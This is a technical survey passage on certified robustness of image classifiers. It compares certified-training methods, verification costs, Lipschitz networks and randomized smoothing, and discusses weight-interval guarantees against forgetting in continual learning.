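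| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, published | CC-Dist, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% / 65.08% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 81.04% / 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% / 35.84% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 54.32% / 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% / 28.19% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 43.79% / 23.57% |

Compared with the published figures, AD-CERT certifies 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points more images, but its natural accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. Its advantage over the retrained networks is much larger. When Melis and colleagues used the same teacher, training program and verifier for both methods, AD-CERT certified 3.52 points more on average.

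That controlled comparison probably understates CC-Dist. At 2/255 the retrained network certified nearly five points less than De Palma's, and his six runs vary too little for chance to explain the drop. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. They say that the most important ones match De Palma's, that the teacher is the main remaining difference, and that more tuning might reduce the gap. CC-Dist may simply be more sensitive to its teacher. AD-CERT's figures also change slightly between the two comparisons, from 65.08% to 65.20% at 2/255 and from 35.84% to 35.60% at 8/255. The 0.24-point change at 8/255 is almost as large as AD-CERT's lead over the published CC-Dist at that radius.

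### How much of the progress was tuning?

The disagreement over CC-Dist is one case of a wider problem. Researchers who propose a new method usually copy the results of older ones from earlier papers, which used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a software library and benchmark, to remove these differences. They trained every method in the same program, searched systematically for good settings, and certified all the networks with one verifier, MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected batch normalisation, because some earlier programs changed its statistics more than once before a single weight update.

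Almost every method improved after retuning, and older ones often improved more. In the published figures for MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified error (the share of images without a certificate) was 8.15% higher than that of the best newer method. After retuning, the difference was 2.48%. The methods also fail on largely the same images. At that radius, six certified networks all failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures had been independent, they would have had practically no failures in common. Mao and colleagues conclude that some images are hard to certify whatever the training method.

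CTBench still gives one network per method and setting, chosen mainly for certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, its MTL-IBP network certified 27.73% of images, up from 26.09%, but natural accuracy fell from 37.56% to 35.97%, so neither network is clearly better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared each method's whole Pareto front, the trade-off curve of networks for which no other network is at least as good in both accuracies and better in one.

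To find these curves, they ran an automatic search for every method and setting, with 100 trials from each of three random starting points. The search could change the learning rate, the schedule, the attack, the training radius and the method's own parameters, such as α. They evaluated each trial network with fast incomplete bounds and ran a complete verifier only on the most promising ones. The next table shows how three rounds of tuning changed natural and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks for each method, and the last column uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

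| Dataset and radius | Method | Original | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
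| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% / 17.87% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62% / 17.93% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
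| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.6. At 8/255, all four methods are within one point of each other, and each contributes networks to the combined curve. IBP and CROWN-IBP benefited from a gradual change from the natural loss to the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues had used this gradual change in 2018, but later authors dropped it.

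The newer losses keep an advantage at small radii. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is nine points higher than IBP's even after both have had the same search, a slightly larger gap than in the original papers. Of the two leading methods, SABR tends to give the highest natural accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. SABR also gained more than eight points on TinyImageNet with no change to the method, which is more than most of the improvements claimed for new methods.

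### In defence of single comparisons

A single network per method can be enough to show that a change helps, without a trade-off curve, if the change raises both standard and certified accuracy while everything else stays the same. In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist improves both accuracies over CC-IBP, with six runs for each method and the same α.

Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search, and they acknowledge that a lucky run can put a configuration on the curve. When they trained the chosen configurations with three random seeds, some were dominated by others. The standard deviation was at most about half a point, so they disregard smaller differences. AD-CERT's lead over the published CC-Dist in certified accuracy is below that threshold.

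Choosing among 300 networks by their results on the test images also makes the chosen networks look better than they are. Kaulen and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by setting aside a fifth of the training images and choosing the settings on those. At 2/255, the resulting curves lay entirely below those tuned on test images. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but they conclude that earlier papers, most of which also tuned on test images, substantially overstated how well their networks generalise.

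A full search may not be necessary either. Kaulen and colleagues took the published settings for MTL-IBP, changed only α, and trained 20 networks for each CIFAR-10 radius. The resulting trade-off curves were competitive with those from the full search, although the search found some better networks at 2/255. Researchers who already have good values for the other settings can thus show a trade-off with fairly little compute by varying only α.

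This reply can justify claiming that a particular change helped, but not that a method is the best. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues presented AD-CERT's 40.06% natural and 28.19% certified accuracy as the best certified result so far. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network has higher natural and certified accuracy, and was trained without a teacher. Their search did not include CC-Dist or AD-CERT, so it is unknown how well distillation would perform with the same amount of tuning.

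### Standings in August 2026

For each setting, the final table lists the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks compared here, followed by results for some with higher natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a specialised Lipschitz architecture certifies more images than any of these networks. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs, while the others come from single networks.

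The difference in time limits probably matters little. Kaulen and colleagues got the same curves when they reduced the limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 on CIFAR-10 and to 250 on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Natural | Certified | Source | Verifier and limit per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN |
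| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 300 s |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | De Palma | OVAL, 600 s |
| | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues | α,β-CROWN |
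| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% | De Palma | OVAL, 600 s |
| | SABR, retuned | 56.06% | 34.26% | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| | SABR, retuned | 40.61% | 28.86% | Kaulen and colleagues | α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% | De Palma | OVAL, 600 s |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma | OVAL, 600 s |

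## Why certificates are costly at scale

The CC-Dist networks that certify about 14% of ImageNet64 have only seven layers. On a single graphics card, De Palma took roughly four days to train such a network and twelve more to verify it. Larger networks raise four separate problems: computing bounds during training takes time and memory, proving robustness afterwards takes more time, the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and keeping them tight during training lowers natural accuracy.

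### Computing bounds during training

Suppose an ordinary training step takes time T. IBP passes two limits per neuron through the network instead of one value, so its step takes about 2T regardless of network size. The time for linear bounds depends on how many rows of coefficients the program sends back through the network, because each row takes about as much work as an ordinary backward pass. The table combines these row counts with the step times that Mao and colleagues list in CTBench. M is the number of attack steps, K the number of classes and N the number of hidden neurons.

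| Training method | Rows per image | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 2T |
| PGD | 0 | (M + 1)T |
| SABR, MTL-IBP | 0 | (M + 2)T |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 1 | 4T |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | K − 1 | grows with K · T |
| CROWN | about N | grows with N · T |

With loss fusion, the time hardly depends on the number of classes. Without it, if every row added 2T, a step would take 20T for the nine margins of CIFAR-10 and 400T for the 199 margins of TinyImageNet. Graphics cards process many rows at once, so the actual increase is smaller as long as the rows fit in memory. CROWN needs a row for every hidden neuron. Making a network twice as deep doubles both T and the number of hidden neurons, N, so a CROWN step takes four times as long, while an IBP step takes twice as long.

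Memory is often the tighter limit. A layer with 64 channels of 64 by 64 values has 262,144 neurons. For a batch of 128 images, one row of 32-bit coefficients takes about 134 MB, and 199 rows take 26.7 GB. This explains why linear bounds without loss fusion ran out of memory on TinyImageNet. CROWN would need 275 GB for a single image to store a coefficient for every pair of neurons in two such layers, though many of these coefficients are zero in convolutional networks, which allows some savings.

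Mao and colleagues also measured total times for CNN-7. Each entry gives hours of training followed by hours of verification on a single graphics card. They used a different card for 8/255 than for the other two settings, so only times in the same column are comparable.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.8 / – | 17.8 / – | 27.8 / – |
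| IBP | 3.3 / 36 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 18.6 / 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 7.5 / 53 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 56 / 3.6 |
| SABR | 6.7 / 44 | 11.4 / 18 | 31 / 5.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 / 75 | 6.1 / 16 | 42 / 1.4 |

IBP trained faster than PGD in every setting, and at 8/255 it took less than a fifth of the time. CROWN-IBP took two to three times as long as IBP, roughly as the formulas predict. Training time therefore does not explain why certified networks have stayed small, at least for methods that use interval bounds. Better hardware would also shorten training, because the work is mostly matrix multiplication, and more memory would allow more rows.

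### Proving robustness afterwards

In CTBench, the verifier first tries interval bounds, then CROWN-IBP's linear bounds, and runs branch and bound only on the remaining images. The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that Mao and colleagues had certified at 2/255 after each stage.

| Training method | Intervals | Linear bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
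| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Out of 10,000 images, branch and bound certifies only 142 more for the IBP network, compared with 4,110 more for the MTL-IBP network. The newer losses have higher certified accuracy partly because they rely more on branch and bound.

The amount of work depends on the share of unstable ReLUs. Mao and colleagues estimated this share by sampling 50 images in each perturbation ball and counting the neurons that were on for some samples and off for others. Sampling gives a lower bound on the share, and interval bounds give an upper bound. The share was between 0.97% and 1.26% for the IBP network and between 1.53% and 3.42% for the MTL-IBP network. In a network with 100,000 hidden neurons, 1% would be 1,000 unstable neurons, which have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on/off patterns.

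A verifier can usually stop long before it has split every unstable neuron, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of levels of splitting. Suppose the lower bound on a margin starts at −0.48 and each split raises it by 0.05 in both halves. The bound becomes positive after 10 levels, with 1,024 pieces. If each split raises it by only 0.02, the proof takes 25 levels and 33.6 million pieces. At 10,000 pieces per second, the last level alone takes a tenth of a second in the first case and 56 minutes in the second. When more neurons are unstable, each one tends to cause a smaller part of the error, so each split raises the bound less.

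Researchers therefore set a time limit per image. De Palma allows 600 seconds, a third of the limit he and his co-authors used in 2024, and CTBench allows 1,000. If every one of 10,000 test images used its full limit, one card would need

10,000 × 600 s = 6 million seconds, or about 69 days,

and about 116 days with CTBench's limit. The measured times are much shorter because most images are quick to prove or refute, or need no verification because the network already misclassifies them. The difficult images take up most of the time. For the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, 328 images remained undecided. At 1,000 seconds each they would take 91 hours, more than the 75 hours measured for the whole test set, so some of them must have ended early.

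Networks without certified training come much closer to the worst case. About 72% of the CIFAR-10 images were undecided for De Palma's adversarially trained teacher at 2/255. At 600 seconds per undecided image, verifying the whole test set would take about 50 days, so he tested only the first 500 images.

Images can be verified in parallel, so 100 cards could finish the 69-day worst case in 17 hours. But a card twice as fast can search only one more level of splits in the same time, so it settles few of the difficult images. Switching to a different verifier does not help much either. Mao and colleagues compared two leading verifiers on CIFAR-10, and they disagreed on only 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255. According to De Palma, branch and bound is also too slow to check each new image in a system that must respond in real time.

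### Looseness that grows with depth and width

Interval bounds can loosen quickly even in a network without ReLUs. One example uses a layer with n inputs and n outputs whose weights are all 1/√n or −1/√n, with the signs arranged so that applying the layer twice returns the original input. Such layers exist whenever n is a power of two. For n = 2, the outputs are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

Every output adds up n terms of size r/√n, so the interval rule multiplies the radius r by √n at each layer. After an even number k of such layers, the true radius is still r, because the layers have cancelled in pairs. The interval radius is

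n^(k/2) · r

Six layers widen the intervals by a factor of 8 at width n = 2 and 262,144 at width n = 64. Doubling the depth squares this factor, and doubling the width of the six-layer network multiplies it by 8.

Backward substitution is exact for a network with only linear layers, but its errors build up in a network with ReLUs, because bounds that are too wide at one layer make more neurons in the next count as unstable.

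IBP training counteracts this growth, but it works less well beyond about seven layers. A faster GPU would only compute the same loose bound sooner, though better hardware can help indirectly by making it feasible to train larger networks on tighter bounds.

### Natural accuracy given up for tight bounds

CTBench lets us separate the accuracy a network loses by becoming robust from the accuracy it loses by making that robustness provable. The table compares natural accuracy for CNN-7 after standard, PGD and MTL-IBP training.

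| Dataset and radius | Standard | PGD | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.74% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 78.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 54.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 35.97% |

Most of the natural accuracy that certified training loses on CIFAR-10 is lost in making the network certifiable. At 2/255, PGD training lowers natural accuracy by 2.6 points, and making the network certifiable lowers it by almost 10 more. At 8/255, PGD training lowers it by about 13 points and making the network certifiable by about 24 more, even though the PGD and MTL-IBP networks are almost equally accurate under attack (35.93% and 36.02%).

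Part of the reason may be that certified networks use less of their capacity. Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that an unperturbed image activates. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one, but none of the certified methods did. Activating fewer neurons does not always lower accuracy, though. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP activated fewer neurons than IBP and had higher natural and certified accuracy.

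Better loss functions have recovered some of the accuracy lost in certified training, but faster hardware does not restore it. On TinyImageNet, the natural accuracy of De Palma's CC-Dist student was only 3.4 points below its teacher's. On ImageNet64, the gap was still 12 points (28.17% against 40.30%).

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

All four costs come from computing bounds for ordinary ReLU networks. It would be wrong to conclude from them that certification in general cannot scale, because other approaches avoid some of these costs. One is to design the network so that its output can change only slowly. A function f is K-Lipschitz if

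‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

Most of this work measures both distances with the ℓ2 norm. If the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, the difference between two of its scores can change at most √2 times as fast as the input. An image whose smallest margin is m is therefore certified against every change of length less than m/√2. A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of about 0.35. The certificate is deterministic, like those from bound propagation, and computing it takes one forward pass and no branching.

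The constant K for a network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, but this product can be far larger than K. If each of six layers can double some distance, the product is 64, even if the layers never all double the same distance. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve all ℓ2 distances. The matrices that widened the intervals by a factor of 262,144 are orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound for the same six layers is 1.

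Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. Two changes made it possible for its own network to have one to two billion, roughly 60 to 120 times as many as CNN-7.

- Ordinary gradient descent would make a matrix lose its orthogonality, and earlier methods restored it with expensive operations. LipNeXt instead multiplies the matrix by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is always orthogonal. When the update is small, the first few terms of a power series are accurate enough, so each update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors accumulate, and once per pass through the data the program replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.
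- LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter merely shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of the features in each direction.

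Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1, and accuracy kept improving as they enlarged the network. Deterministic certificates can therefore scale to billions of parameters. But this approach does not help with an existing network, because a network has to be built and trained as a Lipschitz network from the start. In practice, the certificate also depends on how closely the final weights satisfy the assumed bound and on rounding, which Murray studied for this kind of certifier.

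### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results are not comparable

To cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of at least ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values, because changing every value by ε produces a perturbation of that ℓ2 length. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, the required radius is 0.43 for ε = 2/255 and 1.74 for ε = 8/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255, which is less than one step in pixel intensity.

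The ℓ2 ball nevertheless contains changes that the ℓ∞ ball excludes. With an ℓ2 radius of 1, a single pixel value can change from 0 to 1. Mao and colleagues therefore consider interval bounds useless at such radii, because a box around the ball would contain every possible image. That argument assumes a box drawn around the input. The first layer can instead use the ℓ2 ball directly, as linear bounds do, but later layers of an interval method must still use boxes.

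Orthogonal matrices do not solve the ℓ∞ problem either, because the layer with weights of ±1/√n can turn a change of ε in every input into a change of ε√n in one output. SortNet, which De Palma includes in his comparison, is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it certifies 40.39% of images, compared with 35.52% for CC-Dist, with nearly the same natural accuracy. At 2/255 it certifies 56.94% against 64.60%, and on ImageNet64 at 1/255 it certifies 9.54% against 13.96%. So Lipschitz networks have an advantage at the larger ℓ∞ radius, but not at the smaller ones or on larger images.

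### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any classifier without analyzing its internal computations. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and predicts the most common class. The certificate applies to this majority vote, not to the original classifier.

Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has probability p. If someone changes the image by an ℓ2 distance r, that probability can fall no lower than

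Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. The class keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds one half, which gives a certified radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16. The formula does not depend on the network's depth or width, so looseness does not build up from layer to layer.

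The program doesn't know p, so it estimates a lower limit from samples. The certificate therefore holds only with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a failure probability chosen beforehand. If α is 0.001, up to ten in 10,000 certificates may be false on average. Even if all N noisy copies receive the same class, the lower limit on p is only α^(1/N). With σ = 0.5 and this α, 2,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 1.35, and 100,000 copies at most 1.91. Each copy needs a forward pass, so certification takes thousands of times as much computation as an ordinary prediction. The passes are independent, so better hardware can shorten the time they take.

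In randomized smoothing, more noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) argues that no single noise level σ works well at both small and large radii. The method uses one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and another to classify it. The certificate must ensure that neither the chosen σ nor the class changes, so its radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 15.6% to 20% over earlier methods with image-dependent noise, at ℓ2 radii from 0.5 to 1. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

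Smoothing has so far been weaker for ℓ∞ perturbations. In a preliminary comparison on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues compared the results of a recent smoothing method designed for this norm with those of MTL-IBP. The smoothing method's best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, while MTL-IBP reached 64.41% and 35.41%.

### Guarantees that hold only on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) argue in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that smoothing wastes computation because most images a system receives are not attacks. They replace the slow certificate with a quick test, or proxy. One proxy accepts a prediction if its score is above a threshold, which they set using unlabelled calibration images so that the proxy rarely accepts a prediction that a perturbation has changed.

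Ordinary calibration would cover only unperturbed images, so they use the smoothing formula to leave room for attacks. Suppose the target is at most 5% false approvals, with σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. In the version that takes one noisy copy of each calibration image, the permitted rate becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5) ≈ 2.7%

With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold can then allow at most 26 false approvals.

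The table shows their results for a ResNet on ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The passes include those on the 50 noisy copies used to determine the predicted class.

| Method | Guarantee | Images approved | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | for each image, with high probability | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | on average over images | 56.11% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | on average over images | 72.35% | 829 |

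The combined method approves slightly more images than smoothing because the proxy accepts some that smoothing cannot certify. Those images have no certificate of their own. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite an earlier deterministic method that needs one forward pass and correctly classifies and certifies 35.0% of images, compared with 56.08% for smoothing. The architectures differ, so the gap is not due to the certificates alone.

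A 5% target guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all future images will be false approvals, meaning the proxy approves them after a perturbation has changed their prediction. This average includes the random choice of calibration images, so the rate for a particular calibration set can be higher. The share of approvals that are false can also be higher. If the proxy approves 5,611 of 10,000 images and 500 of those approvals are false, nearly 9% of its approvals are wrong.

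The guarantee also does not limit the error for any particular class. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equal in size, a 5% average would allow every image in 50 classes to be a false approval. This may be acceptable if the system's owner cares about the total number of errors and the images come from the same source as the calibration set. Like certified accuracy on a test set, the guarantee gives no assurance against an attacker who chooses the starting image.

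## Certifying changed weights in continual learning

A robustness certificate is no longer valid once the weights change. In continual learning, the weights change with every new task, usually after the earlier data are no longer available. Forgetting is the accuracy the network loses on an earlier task while it trains on a later one.

A common test is Split-MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five pairs that the network learns one at a time. There are three settings:

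- In task-incremental learning, the user tells the network which pair an image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. Each task usually has its own output layer.
- In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the images change. The network might always have to say whether a digit is odd or even.
- In class-incremental learning, the network has to pick the right digit from all those it has seen, without knowing the pair.

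Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, 2022) trained a network on the five pairs with ordinary gradient descent. Its final average accuracy was 96.27% in the task-incremental setting, 64.58% in the domain-incremental one and 19.01% in the class-incremental one. Training on all the data at once gave at least 98.49% in each setting. A network that has learned the last pair well and answers "eight" or "nine" to everything would score about 19%.

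### From a ball of images to a box of weights

A certificate against forgetting has the same form as a robustness certificate, but the image and the weights change places. Writing the margin as a function of both, the two statements are:

- Robustness: for every x′ in B_ε(x), mᵢ(x′, θ) > 0, with the weights θ fixed.
- No forgetting: for every θ′ in T, mᵢ(x, θ′) > 0, with the image x fixed.

The set T is usually a box, with one interval for each parameter. If a verifier proves the second statement for 92% of a task's images, every network in the box classifies at least 92% of the task's images correctly. This includes networks trained later, whatever the data and training method. But the guarantee covers only the original images, so a network in the box may still misclassify a slightly perturbed copy.

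The true minimum accuracy over the box can be higher than the certified share. Suppose one image is misclassified only in the left half of the box and another only in the right half. Neither image has a certificate for the whole box, yet every network in the box gets at least one of them right.

### Products of two uncertain numbers

A linear layer with known weights needs no approximation. When the weights vary, only the first layer can still be handled exactly, because its inputs are fixed pixel values. Later layers multiply an uncertain weight w by an uncertain input v, and the product is not linear in w and v together.

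For intervals, the extreme products occur at the corners. If w and v both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.81 and 1.21. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a slightly looser rule that needs only matrix products. With centres μ and radii r, it gives

centre = μ_w μ_v, radius = |μ_w| r_v + r_w |μ_v| + r_w r_v

In the example, the centre is 1 and the radius is 0.21, so the lower limit is 0.79 instead of 0.81. This multiplication takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

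Linear relaxation replaces the product with a linear function of both factors. Here, the inequality used to bound products inside a Transformer gives wv ≥ 0.9w + 0.9v − 0.81. This bound is exact at the lowest corner and 0.01 too low at the centre. Backward substitution can then continue until only weights and known pixel values remain.

Small changes to the weights also add up from layer to layer. Take ten layers of one neuron each, with every weight between 0.9 and 1.1, no biases and an input of 1. The output is the product of the ten weights, so it lies between

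0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

This range is exact because all ten weights can be at their lower or upper ends at once, so a better bounding method could not narrow it. The matrix rule gives a looser range, with a lower limit of −0.59 without ReLUs.

If the output has to stay above 0.5, each of the ten weights can fall by at most 6.7% when all of them can change, but a single weight can fall by almost 50% when the other nine are fixed. Later methods freeze most of a network so that the remaining weights can change more.

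### Certifying a flat loss

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* uses bounds over varying weights to study generalisation, not to prevent forgetting. It examines the hypothesis, held by some researchers, that networks do better on new data if their loss is flat, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change.

The experiment used small three-layer networks trained on 10% or 1% of the images in MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The new training objective was an upper bound on the loss over all weights within a given ℓ2 distance of the current ones. In the evaluation, each layer's weights could move by up to 1% of their total length. On MNIST, the guaranteed limit on the increase in loss was between 2.79 and 4.77 with standard training, and between 0.95 and 1.83 with the new objective.

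The bounds therefore became much smaller, but even 0.95 is above log 2 (about 0.69), so this average does not guarantee correct predictions. Test accuracy also tended to be higher, especially with large batches, though according to the paper, side effects of the objective could explain this.

### InterContiNet: one box inside another

InterContiNet, a method by Wołczyk and colleagues, uses weight intervals to address forgetting. It gives every parameter an interval with centre W and radius ε, and trains on each task in two phases.

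1. Train the centres with the ordinary loss, without letting them leave the previous task's box.
2. Fix the centres and start with the widest intervals that still fit in the previous box. Then shrink them by minimising the certified loss, until the guaranteed accuracy exceeds a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy.

Each box of allowed weights lies inside the previous one, so every certificate for an earlier task remains valid. If the network reaches 95.3% accuracy on the first task and the certificate guarantees 95% of that accuracy, its accuracy on that task's training images can never fall below about 90.5%.

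To keep the boxes nested without a separate check, InterContiNet trains two unrestricted numbers μ and ν for each parameter. With W* and ε* for the previous centre and radius, the new values are

W = W* + tanh(μ) · ε*, ε = σ(ν) · (distance from W to the nearer end of the old interval)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1 and the sigmoid σ between 0 and 1, the new interval always stays inside the old one. But moving a weight makes its interval narrower. If the old interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the new interval can be at most 0.5 to 0.7. A weight that moves halfway to the edge of its interval for each task loses at least half the interval's width each time.

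The table shows average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to important weights, and LwF (learning without forgetting) trains the network to keep reproducing its old outputs.

| Dataset | Setting | SGD | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | task | 96.27% | 97.01% | 97.03% | 98.93% |
| | domain | 64.58% | 76.90% | 82.76% | 77.77% |
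| | class | 19.01% | 18.90% | 49.37% | 40.73% |
| Split-CIFAR-10 | task | 64.74% | 67.33% | 93.03% | 72.64% |
| | domain | 69.22% | 70.26% | 76.97% | 69.48% |
| | class | 15.56% | 11.83% | 13.89% | 19.07% |

On Split-MNIST, InterContiNet did best in the task-incremental setting and came second to LwF in the class-incremental setting. On CIFAR-10, it was usually close to EWC, but well behind LwF in two of the three settings.

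The guaranteed accuracies can be much lower than these measured ones. Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction to 80% or 90% on MNIST, but to 10% on CIFAR-10. At 10%, a network that reaches 95% accuracy on a task is guaranteed only 9.5%. Guessing would give 50% in the task- and domain-incremental settings, where each question has two possible answers. The CIFAR-10 results show that a network can learn within nested boxes, but they offer almost no guarantee against forgetting.

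Wołczyk and colleagues name other limits. The guarantee covers the training images, not new ones. Very long sequences of tasks or very deep networks could shrink the box until the network can learn nothing more. The networks also had to omit batch normalisation, because its running statistics would change during later tasks by amounts that nobody can bound beforehand. The shrinking phase was hard to tune, with learning rates ranging from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite this range as a symptom of numerical instability.

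### HINT: intervals in a smaller space

A network can have millions of weights, and InterContiNet needs an interval for each. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) moves the intervals to a much smaller space. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork's input is a short list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents a task.

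HINT puts a box around each task's embedding. Interval bound propagation through the hypernetwork turns this box into intervals for the classifier's weights, and propagating those intervals through the classifier gives the certified loss on the task's images. The user can keep a separate embedding for each task or look for one that works for all tasks.

The second option requires the embedding boxes to overlap, and their construction ensures this. Each box has radius γ/M in every coordinate, where M is the number of coordinates per embedding and γ is a constant. Each coordinate of the centre is (γ/M) · cos(a), where a is trainable. This is always within γ/M of zero, so every box contains the point zero, and the boxes still overlap when training moves them.

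An old task's certificate may no longer apply after later training, because the hypernetwork's own weights also change with each task. HINT penalises changes in the hypernetwork's output at the centre or the two ends of an old embedding box, which discourages drift but does not rule it out. Suppose a weight's certified interval for the first task ran from 0.9 to 1.1. If the hypernetwork later produces 0.92 to 1.13 from the same embedding, the weight may be 1.12, which the certificate does not cover.

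Krukowski and colleagues say that their guarantee holds only as long as this regularisation remains effective. Their theorem assumes that, after the last task, the hypernetwork still gives correct outputs throughout every old task's box, and concludes that it also does so throughout the overlap of the boxes. This assumption is most of what a guarantee against forgetting should prove. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparisons because it is not strictly sound.

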